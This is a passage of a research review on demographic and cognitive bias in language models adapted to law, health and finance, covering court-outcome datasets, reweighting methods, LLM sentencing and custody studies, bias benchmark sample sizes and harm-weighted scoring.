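A model trained on the text of judgments can pick up associations from their wording. When developers fine-tune a model to predict outcomes, each training example also includes the court's decision as its label. That decision can be unfair even when every sentence of the case description is neutral, just as a nurse can attach a biased rating to a neutral triage note.

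Suppose a court grants bail to 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, although the groups are the same size and their cases are otherwise alike. Fine-tuning minimises a quantity called the loss, which is lowest when the model predicts the court's own rates, 0.6 and 0.4, so a perfectly trained model reproduces the disparity exactly. If the model has to answer yes or no, it is most accurate when it predicts bail for everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which makes it right 60% of the time. A model that ignored the group would be fairer but right only half the time.

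Real courts treat similar cases differently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, cites studies of court decisions that found signs of bias against out-groups and of more lenient treatment of women. It also cites extreme variation between judges in asylum cases, even where courts assigned the cases at random. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes an analysis by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta in which institutional details, such as the judge and the court's location, were more useful for predicting asylum decisions than legal explanations, such as the grounds for persecution.

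### Four sets of court cases

Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, assembled four datasets for measuring how well models predict legal labels for different groups:

| Source | Cases | What the model predicts | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 11,000 | Which articles of the European Convention the state violated, if any | Defendant state, applicant's gender and age |
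| US Supreme Court | 9,262 | Which of 14 subject areas the case belongs to | Type of respondent, liberal or conservative decision |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | 85,000 | Whether the court approved or dismissed the request | Language, area of law, region |
| Chinese criminal courts | About 100,000 | Length of the prison sentence, in six bands | Defendant's gender, region |

The US task does not involve predicting a decision, so label bias matters less there. Wehnert and colleagues searched the Swiss cases for objectionable words.

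For each dataset, the researchers took a small general model, continued its pre-training on the training cases, and fine-tuned it to predict the labels. They trained on older cases, tested on newer ones, and averaged the results of five runs. The starting models could not perform these tasks before fine-tuning, so there is no comparison of the models before and after adaptation. The results therefore show performance gaps between groups in the adapted models, but not how adaptation changed those gaps.

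The score is macro-F1, the average of the $F_1$ scores for the possible labels, which the researchers calculated separately for each group. These are the highest and lowest scores for eight of the ten attributes, with each group's share of the training cases:

| Attribute | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| European cases, defendant state | Central and Eastern Europe, 70.2 (80%) | Other states, 48.7 (20%) |
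| European cases, gender | Women, 60.6 (23%) | Men, 54.4 (77%) |
| European cases, age | 36 to 65, 59.7 (68%) | 35 or under, 46.2 (14%) |
| Swiss cases, language | French, 70.6 (35%) | Italian, 65.2 (5%) |
| Swiss cases, area of law | Criminal, 83.4 (25%) | Public, 56.9 (31%) |
| Swiss cases, region | Eastern Switzerland, 73.6 (12%) | Federation, 63.9 (3%) |
| Chinese cases, gender | Men, 60.3 (92%) | Women, 60.1 (8%) |
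| Chinese cases, region | Beijing, 66.8 (21%) | Sichuan, 56.4 (14%) |

(The paper's text gives the European gender gap as 16.2 points, but the scores differ by 6.2. For the defendant state, another of its tables implies a gap of 16.6 points instead of 21.5.)

These gaps measure differences in how well the model predicts decisions about each group, not differences in the decisions. In the bail example, the model that predicts bail for all of group A and none of group B has the same macro-F1 for both groups. The tiny gap between Chinese men and women therefore does not show that the courts or the model treat them equally.

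### What explains the gaps

Having fewer training cases explains only some of the low scores. Chalkidis and colleagues found that the smallest group had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes. The model did better on European cases brought by women, although it was trained on far fewer of them.

Differences in the labels better explain the largest European gap. For states outside Central and Eastern Europe, 57% of the test cases were in the class the model predicted worst, compared with 7% for states in that region. The mix of outcomes also changed more for these states outside the region between the training and test years. But it changed more for women than for men too, and the model scored higher for women.

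*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) used 4,500 of the same European cases, each involving a violation of exactly one of five common articles. The model therefore had to predict which article the state had violated, but not whether it had violated any. Eastern European states still accounted for 80% of the training cases, yet the gap between the two groups of states was only 0.2 points. This suggests that the mix of outcomes contributed more to the gap in *FairLex* than group size did, although the later study also used a larger model.

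Subject matter explains part of the Swiss results. Public law cases, which are the hardest to predict, make up 42% of the Federation's cases and 27% of those from Eastern Switzerland. If the extra 15 percentage points replaced criminal cases, they would lower the Federation's score by roughly $0.15 \times (83.4 - 56.9) \approx 4$ points, less than half of the 9.7-point gap. (This is only a rough guide, because macro-F1 scores do not average in this way.)

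The rest of the gap between the regions appears in criminal law, where Eastern Switzerland scored 87.0 and the Federation 72.8. In public law, they scored almost the same, 55.9 and 54.5. The gap between French and Italian cases is also larger in criminal law, at about 13 points, than in public law, at about one point. A shortage of Italian training cases might explain the language gap in criminal law, but it did not produce a similar gap in public law.

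The gap between areas of law may come more from the courts than from the model. Chalkidis and colleagues cite the Swiss dataset's creators, who suggested that criminal case law is more consistent and has fewer unusual judgments.

### Training for the group with the highest loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a small group has little influence on the result. The researchers tried several methods that give groups more equal influence. All the methods start by putting the same number of cases from each group into every batch of training examples.

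Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, then gives more weight to groups on which the model is doing badly. If $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average loss for group $g$ and $\hat{w}_g$ its previous weight, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{DRO} = \sum_g w_g \mathcal{L}_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{\hat{w}_g\, e^{\mathcal{L}_g}}{\sum_h \hat{w}_h\, e^{\mathcal{L}_h}}$$

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, the first update changes their weights to 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stay the same, the next update changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73, so the second group has a growing influence on how the model changes.

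V-REx, or risk extrapolation, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty proportional to the variance of the group losses. The model can reduce this penalty by improving on the worse group, but also by getting worse on the better one.

In the table, the first figure is the worst group's score, and the figure in brackets is the standard deviation of scores across groups.

| Attribute | Ordinary training | Group DRO | V-REx |
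|---|---|---|---|
| European cases, defendant state | 44.9 (8.3) | 49.8 (5.2) | 48.3 (6.3) |
| European cases, age | 46.2 (5.9) | 44.3 (6.2) | 49.8 (4.5) |
| Swiss cases, language | 65.0 (2.1) | 69.9 (0.6) | 62.4 (3.5) |
| Swiss cases, area of law | 56.9 (9.6) | 52.6 (5.6) | 56.0 (8.9) |
| Chinese cases, gender | 60.1 (0.6) | 57.9 (1.3) | 58.3 (0.7) |

Group DRO worked well for Swiss languages, but it raised the worst group's score for only four of the ten attributes, and V-REx did so for three. For the defendant state, balancing the batches alone raised the worst score to 48.9, most of the way to Group DRO's result. Group DRO narrowed the differences between Swiss areas of law by making the model worse in all of them. The average score fell from 69.4 to 57.5, and public law, the group it was supposed to help, lost four points.

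Both methods change how much each training case counts, which does not address some causes of the gaps. Reweighting old cases does not help if the mix of outcomes later changes, and it cannot supply a fact that decided a case but is missing from its description. A model may also fit every group's training cases well, which leaves little loss to reweight, and still do worse on one group's new cases. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Group DRO increased the gap on the reduced set of European cases from 0.2 to 3.0 points.

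A more recent attempt also failed. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) fine-tuned LegalBERT on European cases with a penalty that changed how the model represented words for warmth and competence, two traits central to many stereotypes. Over five runs, the average difference in positive predictions between groups rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity.

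The gender result shows little about women, because the researchers sorted documents by whether they contained any of 40 gender keywords, and 931 of the 1,000 test documents did. The model also predicted which rights applicants said the state had violated, not what the court decided.

### Bail decisions in Hindi

In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (2023), Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues tested whether a model trained on real bail decisions would treat Hindu and Muslim names differently. They randomly sampled 10,000 cases from a collection of Hindi court documents from the state of Uttar Pradesh. Judges had denied bail in 64% of these cases. They used the facts and arguments from each case but left out the judge's summary, which could have revealed the result.

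The model was a decision tree, not a language model, and it sorted cases through a series of simple checks. A program grouped the cases' vocabulary into 85 topics. The tree received five keywords from each case's two main topics, along with two crime categories, rather than the full text.

For cases whose keywords included a Hindu or Muslim name, the researchers replaced it with a name from the other religion and measured the difference in the predicted probability that the judge would deny bail. They call this demographic parity, but it is a counterfactual test. The difference was 0.237 overall. It was 0.48 for theft cases and 0.38 for dowry cases, but only 0.071 for murder cases and 0.054 for drug cases.

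These figures don't show which religion the model favoured, so the researchers also counted changed predictions. In 11 murder cases where the model had predicted a denial, Hindu names changed the prediction to bail 69 times and Muslim names 53 times. In three dowry cases where it had predicted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to a denial 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. Girhepuje and colleagues conclude that the model favoured Hindus in murder cases and was biased against them in dowry cases. But Hindu names changed more predictions in both sets, which could happen without any bias if the researchers tried more Hindu names than Muslim ones. They do not report how many they used.

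The researchers also could not separate the effect of unfair decisions by judges from the effect of the sample's make-up. Most people in Uttar Pradesh are Hindu, so the decision tree probably had more cases involving Hindus to learn from. The researchers stress that their results do not show bias in the Indian judiciary.

The names may also have been a clue to the offence. In one published example, the keywords include "Mohammad" alongside the Hindi words for cow slaughter and animals. If judges often denied bail in cow slaughter cases, the tree could have learned to link the name to denial because of the charge. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the actual decisions for Hindu and Muslim applicants with similar charges and records, and retrain the model on equal numbers from each group.

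### General models as judges

In newer studies, researchers ask general models to decide cases directly. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started with 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. They varied 65 such characteristics to produce 177,100 versions of the case facts, then had 16 models propose prison sentences for them.

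With randomness set to its minimum, changing a characteristic altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average. That rate alone could reflect sensitivity to any rewording, so the researchers also looked for changes in a consistent direction. They tested 96 values of the characteristics for each model. At a significance threshold of 0.1, chance alone should produce about ten positive results, and 14 of 15 models had significantly more than chance would predict. (The calculation treats the 96 tests as independent, which they are not, so it probably overstates the certainty.)

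Where gender had a significant effect, the models generally gave women shorter sentences, and rural household registration tended to lead to longer ones. Both patterns match earlier findings about human courts. But some models' sentences also varied with sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so court records are unlikely to be the only source of the bias.

Hu and colleagues report that more accurate models were also more biased, and suggest that both result from learning from real decisions. Random variation in a model's answers could produce the same correlation, because it lowers accuracy and makes biases harder to detect. The researchers did find fewer significant biases in the less consistent models. The models were also poor at predicting real sentences, with an average error of 65 months.

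*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on the European cases from *FairLex* and found a similar pattern. Small Llama models had macro-F1 scores of 12 to 25 and average group differences of 1.3 to 1.7 points. Commercial models scored 46 to 60, with differences of 5.0 to 6.9 points. As with the medical models that found few diagnoses, a low score leaves less room for a gap between groups. As a share of the score, the differences were about 5% to 14% for the Llama models and 8% to 15% for the commercial ones.

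Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, examined a question that people might put to a chatbot themselves. They described a Czech couple's divorce to four models and asked how the parents should divide the care of their children. One parent always had a problem, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the other. These are the average shares of care for the parent with the problem:

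| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Gender effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.37% | 35.35% | 32.82% | 31.76% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.31% | 48.86% | 31.67% | 34.51% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.45% | 32.99% | 27.27% | 30.16% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.74% | 40.72% | 38.51% | 41.55% | −0.1 |

The last column is the difference between Eve and Adam minus the difference between Parent 2 and Parent 1. Eve and Parent 2 had taken parental leave and earned less, so comparing only Eve with Adam would mix the effect of gender with the effects of these circumstances. The subtraction removes the effects of the circumstances, and the apparent advantage for mothers disappears for Llama 3.3. Harašta and colleagues did not test whether the other differences were statistically significant.

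Claude gave Eve an average of 67.9% of the care when she had repeatedly hurt her partner, but gave Parent 2 30.0% in the same position. Since 67.9% is close to the 70% that would go to the other parent, Claude may sometimes have listed the shares in reverse order. This would be hard to check because the researchers generally kept only the extracted figures.

*LLMs on Trial* and the Czech study cannot show what legal fine-tuning does, because neither compares a model before and after it. *InSaAF* (2024) comes closer, finding that fine-tuning LLaMA and LLaMA 2 on Indian legal data improved a score that combines fairness and accuracy. But this score can rise when a model only becomes more accurate, so the improvement alone does not show that the models became fairer.

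### Forecasting a decision and recommending one

Some would argue that a model trained on court decisions should predict what courts do, and that hiding an unfair pattern would only make it wrong. This is right for some purposes. A lawyer advising a client about bail needs to know the client's real chances, and a researcher looking for discrimination in court decisions needs a model that still reflects it.

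Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, built a forecasting model from 2,533 criminal cases in a US city. It predicts which of 20 events, such as a guilty plea or the setting of bond, will happen at the next hearing. They intend it for auditing courts and say that nobody should use it to influence decisions about a defendant. Its mistakes can be informative. In one domestic abuse case, the model gave a 99.5% probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim. The court issued no such order because, according to the clerk's note, it had received no information about the victim.

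When Rosen and Culotta changed a defendant's race, the predicted probabilities moved by 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.0032 when they changed the number of earlier cases. Race may still matter more in this court than this result suggests, because the test holds the charges and the earlier cases fixed, and both may depend on whom the police choose to arrest. Rosen and Culotta did not compare the model's error rates between racial groups.

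A recommendation has to meet a different standard from a prediction, because it concerns what the court should decide under the law. In *LLMs on Trial*, the level of the court was one of the characteristics that most often affected the sentence. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a forecaster can reasonably expect longer sentences there, but a judge should not lengthen a sentence because of the court's rank. A developer training a model to make recommendations would need labels other than past decisions, for instance from several lawyers who decide the same cases without seeing the parties' names.

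Past practice can also go out of date. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 but only 64.5% in 2024. A model trained on the older decisions would overestimate a mother's chances of sole custody, and if judges followed its recommendations, they would return to a practice they had been moving away from.

Even an accurate forecast can have the effect of a decision. Suppose a legal aid office uses the model from the bail example and pays for an application only if the predicted chance of success is above 50%. It will pay for everyone in group A and nobody in group B, although the courts' rates differ by only 20 percentage points. Fewer people in group B will then apply for bail, and the next model will be trained on fewer successful applications from that group.

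## The same models adapted to health, law and finance

The medical and legal studies described so far used different models, training methods and bias tests, so comparing their results cannot show whether medical text changes a model's bias more than legal text does. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) made a more direct comparison by adapting the same three models to health, law and finance with one training procedure. The models, TinyLlama, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, have between 1.1 and 2.6 billion weights and had already been trained to follow instructions.

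### One procedure, three kinds of data

Each field's training set combined two public datasets:

| Field | Sources | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| Health | MedQA (exam questions with four options) and PubMedQA | 9,502 |
| Law | CaseHOLD and CUAD (finding clauses in contracts) | 15,000 |
| Finance | Finance-Alpaca (questions with written answers) and Financial PhraseBank (sentences labelled by sentiment) | 15,000 |

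Paramkusham fine-tuned each model on each set with QLoRA, going through the data three times, and repeated the training with three random seeds. He cut the law and finance sets from more than 60,000 examples each to 15,000 each, and used all of the health set, which was smaller than that. With 32 examples per update, the health models received 891 updates and the others 1,407.

The legal examples were also much longer. The procedure limited each example to 512 tokens, and a contract can be many times that length. If the answer came after the contract, as it usually does in this format, the limit may have removed it from some of the legal examples.

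The sets also differ in the kind of answer they contain. Most of the health examples end in a choice among fixed options, while Finance-Alpaca contains free-text answers and some general instructions unrelated to finance. Paramkusham does not report how often women, Black people or any other group appear in the three sets. Even a clear difference in bias between the fields would therefore be hard to trace to how the data depict people.

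### The bias test was too small

Paramkusham measured bias by giving each model the first 100 questions of BBQ, the question-answering benchmark about stereotypes. Gemma-2's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 after any adaptation, and Llama 3.2's by at most 0.03. The margin of error for a single accuracy score was about 0.10. Paramkusham calls these results "directional only" and leaves a full BBQ evaluation for later.

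TinyLlama's accuracy rose by between 0.017 and 0.080, but from only 0.24. Random guessing would score 0.33 with three options per question, so the adapted versions may only have moved closer to guessing. Two models with the same accuracy can also have different BBQ bias scores, for example if all of one model's wrong answers follow stereotypes but only half of the other's do.

The margin of 0.10 does not quite fit this comparison, because both versions of a model answered the same questions. A paired comparison could detect a smaller difference if very few answers changed. But even if Llama 3.2 lost three correct answers and gained none, the most favourable case for finding an effect of 0.03, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance 25% of the time.

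How many questions would be enough? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. Let $\delta$ be the smallest change that the researcher wants to detect and $D$ the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The number of independent questions needed is

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, \frac{\text{Var}(D)}{\delta^2}$$

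For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the first factor is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \approx 7.85$. Each BBQ answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so $D$ can only be 1, 0 or −1. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, then $\text{Var}(D) = d - \delta^2$. For a change of three percentage points, this gives:

| Questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed to detect a 3-point change | Smallest change detectable with 100 questions |
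|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 860 | 9 points |
| 20% | about 1,740 | 12 points |
| 30% | about 2,610 | 15 points |

In Miller's example, which uses continuous scores, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) also finds that a comparison becomes more powerful when the two models agree more often. An adapted model and its starting model probably agree on most questions, but a researcher would need a trial run to measure how often. A reasonable first estimate is roughly 1,000 to 2,500 questions, or 10 to 25 times as many as Paramkusham used.

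The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but the first 100 questions of BBQ are probably not. Parrish, Chen and colleagues published BBQ as 11 files, one for each demographic category, so the first 100 questions may all be about one category, such as age. They also built the 58,492 questions from 325 templates, an average of 180 per template, so the test may have covered only one or two situations with the names and descriptions changed.

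Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large, so the test would need about nine times as many questions for the same precision. Drawing five questions at random from each BBQ template would give 1,625 questions and cover every situation. Detecting a three-point change within each category would require a sample of this size for every category, but BBQ has only about 30 templates per category.

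The problem is older than current language models. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) considered a system that was 5% more accurate on sentences fitting gender stereotypes. Showing with 95% confidence that it was biased would have required a dataset 3.8 times as large as WinoBias, the largest such dataset then available.

### The field did affect truthfulness

Paramkusham also tested the models on all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers. Here the fields had clearly different effects:

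| Model | Score before | Change after health | Change after law | Change after finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.374 | −0.007 | −0.004 | −0.020 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | −0.069 | −0.008 | −0.056 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | −0.026 | +0.022 | +0.021 |

Scores for the same model and field differed by at most 0.022 between seeds, so chance in training does not explain Gemma-2's losses on health and finance. The number of examples does not explain them either. Gemma-2 received the same number of examples for law and finance but lost seven times as much on finance, and it lost the most on health, which had the fewest examples. The cause could be the subject matter, the form of the answers or the shortened legal texts.

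In another version of the experiment, Paramkusham added misleading statements to about 60% of the examples and shuffled answer options or altered labels in some of them. This changed TruthfulQA scores by no more than about 0.01 compared with the unaltered data. For Gemma-2, the choice of dataset affected scores much more than these deliberate errors. The effects on truthfulness do not predict the effects on bias, but they show that the same procedure can have different results in different fields. The test of 100 BBQ questions could easily have missed a similar pattern in bias.

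### A safety collapse caused by apostrophes

The study's most dramatic early result wrongly showed Llama 3.2's rate of failing to refuse harmful requests rising from 13% to 70% after legal training. Paramkusham gave the models 200 harmful requests and had a program search the start of each answer for phrases such as "I can't". If the program found none, it counted the answer as a failure to refuse.

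The program was looking for straight apostrophes, and the model had often written curly ones. When Paramkusham corrected this and scored the same answers again, the rate was 8.5% before legal training and 10.2% after it. Legal training seems to have changed the model's punctuation far more than its willingness to refuse. (The corrected version of the paper still gives the old figures in a second conclusion left over from the first version.)

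Three training runs did not reveal the problem, because the same faulty program scored all of them. Reading 20 of the supposed failures would probably have revealed it. Bias tests that rely on keywords have the same weakness, and domain adaptation makes it worse by changing how a model writes. If a legal model refused requests about one group with "I can't" and requests about another with "I am unable to", a program that detected only one of these phrases would report unequal treatment.

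### HALF and the weighting of harm

HALF, the framework by Mekky and colleagues that includes the European court cases from *FairLex*, combines bias tests from nine areas of use. It gives each test a weight according to how much harm a biased answer could do:

| Harm | Weight | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medicine, law, recruitment, mental health |
| Moderate | 2 | Education, recommendations, translation |
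| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general chatbots |

The researchers based the levels on whether the harm can be undone, how quickly it occurs and how vulnerable the people affected are. They acknowledge that the weights are value judgements and that the same use can belong to different levels. Translating a patient's consent form, for instance, would count as severe.

The 12 tests measure bias in different units, so the researchers first convert each result to a common scale. If $X_m$ is the bias of model $m$ on one test, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across all the models tested, the model's fairness score on that test is

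$$s_m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_m}}, \qquad z_m = \frac{X_m - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A model with average bias gets 0.5, and a less biased one gets more. The overall score is the weighted average of the 12 test scores, multiplied by 100:

$$\text{HALF}(m) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d w_d \, s_{m,d}}{\sum_d w_d}$$

Mekky and colleagues report that the weights change the ranking considerably and that GPT-4.1 falls from second place to fourth. But the column they call "unweighted" contains only each model's BBQ score multiplied by 100. Averaging all 12 published scores gives a different picture:

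| Model | Published "unweighted" score | Average of the 12 scores | Harm-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3B | 36.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 1B | 22.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Llama 8B | 38.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |

The weights have little effect on the ranking, partly because half of the tests are in the severe group. The only clear change is that o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini swap second and third place. GPT-4.1 is fifth with or without the weights. Medicine counts twice as much as law, although both have a weight of 3, because it has two tests and law has one.

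The scores also cannot show which field has the most bias. Because the formula compares the models only with one another, the average score on any test will be close to 0.5. The published figures average 0.50 on both the medical test with added demographic details and the legal test. The legal average would still be about 0.5 if all eight models became ten times as biased in law.

The small Llama models' low accuracy left less room for gaps between groups, which made the commercial models look worse by comparison. This undermines the researchers' conclusion that law is a common weakness of the commercial models, which all scored below 0.45 in law.

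HALF tests eight general models, none adapted to medicine or law, and finance is not among its nine areas. A developer could run HALF's tests on a model before and after adaptation, but would need to compare the underlying bias measurements as well as the HALF scores, because adding a very biased model to the comparison would change the other models' scores even if their behaviour stayed the same.

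### Five models for financial news

Little research has examined demographic bias in financial language models. Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, tested five of them on a counterfactual task. They used a program to change words related to gender, race or the body in 16,969 sentences from financial news and statements, which produced 125,161 pairs of original and altered sentences. Each model labelled the sentences positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted any change of label within a pair as bias.

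The table gives the share of pairs in which the label changed. The last column is for pairs with two kinds of change at once, such as "he" to "she" and "American" to "Asian".

| Model | Body | Gender | Race | All single changes | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA | 9.23% | 2.77% | 3.25% | 3.99% | 3.23% |
| FinGPT | 5.39% | 6.10% | 6.13% | 6.05% | 5.97% |
| FinBERT | 1.89% | 0.69% | 0.25% | 0.58% | 0.75% |
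| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.69% | 0.70% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.75% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 1.69% | 0.70% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.75% |

For four of the models, about 30% of the biased results that appeared when the researchers made two changes together did not appear when they made either change alone. For FinMA, the figure was 4%.

The last two rows are identical, and the two models also changed their labels on exactly the same pairs. This is very unlikely for models with different designs. A mistake such as loading the same model twice would explain it, so the study may have tested only four models.

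Hadj Kacem and colleagues suggest choosing small models to reduce bias, but the small and large models differ in more than size. FinMA and FinGPT are text generators with seven billion weights, which the researchers describe as based on Llama 2. FinMA's developers fine-tuned it on various financial tasks, while FinGPT's developers used further financial text and LoRA. The other three are much smaller classifiers that can only choose among the three labels. FinBERT had continued pre-training on financial text before its developer fine-tuned it for sentiment, while the other two had only the fine-tuning. The classifiers may be more stable because they specialise in this task, as the triage model did after training on nurses' ratings.

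FinMA and FinGPT reacted to almost entirely different sentences. The study reports only nine pairs that changed both models' labels, but more than 200 would be expected from the rate at which each model's labels changed if those changes were unrelated. If both models do come from Llama 2, this suggests that much of their sensitivity arose during adaptation or from how each one responds to the prompt. The researchers did not test Llama 2, so they could not check how much of the sensitivity existed before adaptation.

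The study also doesn't measure how often harmless edits change a model's label. Some of its edits change the meaning of the news, and a changed label in those cases is not evidence of prejudice. The word list replaces "CEO" with "assistant" and "American" with "Chinese". A chief executive's resignation is usually worse news for a company than an assistant's, and strong American exports may mean something different to an investor than strong Chinese exports. Replacing "Black" with "White" would turn "Black Friday sales" into nonsense.

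Real bias in this task might still matter, for instance if a model rated news about companies run by women more negatively. But the published rates do not show which group a change favours. They also do not measure bias in lending or insurance, where a model's output could directly affect an applicant.

### Why the fields cannot be ranked

These results do not show that financial models are the least biased, because the tests differed. FinBERT changed its label in 0.58% of pairs, while the fine-tuned triage model changed its urgency rating in 5.27% of tests. But the triage model chose among five levels and FinBERT among three labels, and many news sentences are so clearly positive or negative that changing one word rarely changes the label. A test with more borderline cases would give a higher rate for the same model.

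Bias tests in different fields can also measure different things. In HALF, adding a gender or ethnicity to medical questions changed Claude 4's accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the legal test, the standard deviation of Claude 4's scores across groups averaged 6.1 points. The medical test is counterfactual, but the legal test compares performance across groups on real cases, so the legal figure may be larger because one group's cases are harder to predict.

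The tests also compare different groups. The legal test compares applicants by age, gender and the state they are suing, the medical test uses labels such as "Arab" and "Western", and the financial study includes words about the body. A single model that is equally biased in finance and law could therefore have a low rate for gender in finance and a high rate for age in law.

Whether a difference in a model's answers is justified also depends on the field. A patient's sex can change the likely diagnosis, and a country's name can change the meaning of economic news. Test designers have to remove such cases or decide which answers should change, and a field where they do this less thoroughly will appear more biased. Even then, the same rate of bias can cause more harm in one field than in another. A wrong urgency rating can delay a child's treatment, while a wrong label on a news sentence may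 affect nobody. Weights like those in HALF can express this difference in harm, but they are a judgement about consequences and cannot make the underlying measurements comparable.

The precision of the tests also varies, even within one field. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, calculated the smallest difference between two models that each benchmark could reliably detect. For 12 of them, this ranged from 0.008 to 0.087, so a real difference of 0.03 would show up on some and probably go unnoticed on others. Rankings can be uncertain even when all the models are scored on the same test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant.

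### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison would use the same starting models and training procedure for every field, as Paramkusham did. The training sets would also need equal numbers of examples and of tokens, the same answer format and the same share of general data. Multiple-choice questions with four short options would work in all three fields. Another copy of each model, trained on an equal amount of general text in the same format, would show which changes come from further training of any kind.

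Every adapted model would then take every test, including those from the other fields. If $S_t(m)$ is the bias of model $m$ on test $t$, the difference between the effects of legal and medical training is

$$S_t(m_{law}) - S_t(m_{health})$$

Because researchers give both models the same test, the result doesn't depend on whether legal tests are harder than medical ones, as it would if they tested each model only in its own field. The starting model's score cancels out of this subtraction, but they still need it to tell whether either kind of training increased bias. For counterfactual tests, they would also subtract each model's sensitivity baseline.

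The researchers would have to decide whether to equalise how often each group appears in the data. Using the original datasets would measure the effect of typical medical or legal data, including differences in how often groups appear. They could use equalised datasets to see whether the fields still differ for other reasons. Running both versions would show how much of the difference between fields comes from how often each group appears.

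They would also need more than one dataset per field. Exam questions and hospital notes are both medical, but they describe patients very differently. If models trained on these two differ from each other as much as either differs from a legal model, the choice of dataset matters more than the field.

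## Exchanging fine-tuning datasets between models

The choice of starting model may matter even more than the choice of dataset. Comparing their effects requires varying both, as the nine-model experiment did with small models trained from scratch. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with two existing models by swapping their fine-tuning datasets. They used general datasets, not medical or legal ones, and most of the biases they tested are reasoning errors unrelated to demographic groups. But the same design would work with hospital notes or court decisions.

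### Two models and two datasets

The starting models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B, neither of which had been trained to follow instructions. Developers had released a version of OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and a version of T5 fine-tuned on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. On some tests the two versions had opposite biases, which could have come from the starting models or from the datasets.

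Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo and T5 separately on two datasets, Flan and Tulu-2, with three random seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. If the data determined the biases, OLMo and T5 should show similar biases after training on the same dataset, but if the starting model did, OLMo's biases should stay much the same whichever dataset was used. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2.

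They tested 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. A model shows the framing effect, for example, if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Most of the test cases describe a manager's decision in two versions, one neutral and one with a detail that might cause the bias. For stereotyping, that detail is a person's membership of a group. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the detail shifts the model's answers the way the bias predicts, and the researchers treat anything between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero. These are the averages over three seeds for four of the biases:

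| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Favouring one's own group | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The framing effect depended on the starting model and hardly at all on the dataset. Loss aversion depended on the dataset instead, and all six models trained on Tulu-2 scored higher than all six trained on Flan.

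### How the models grouped

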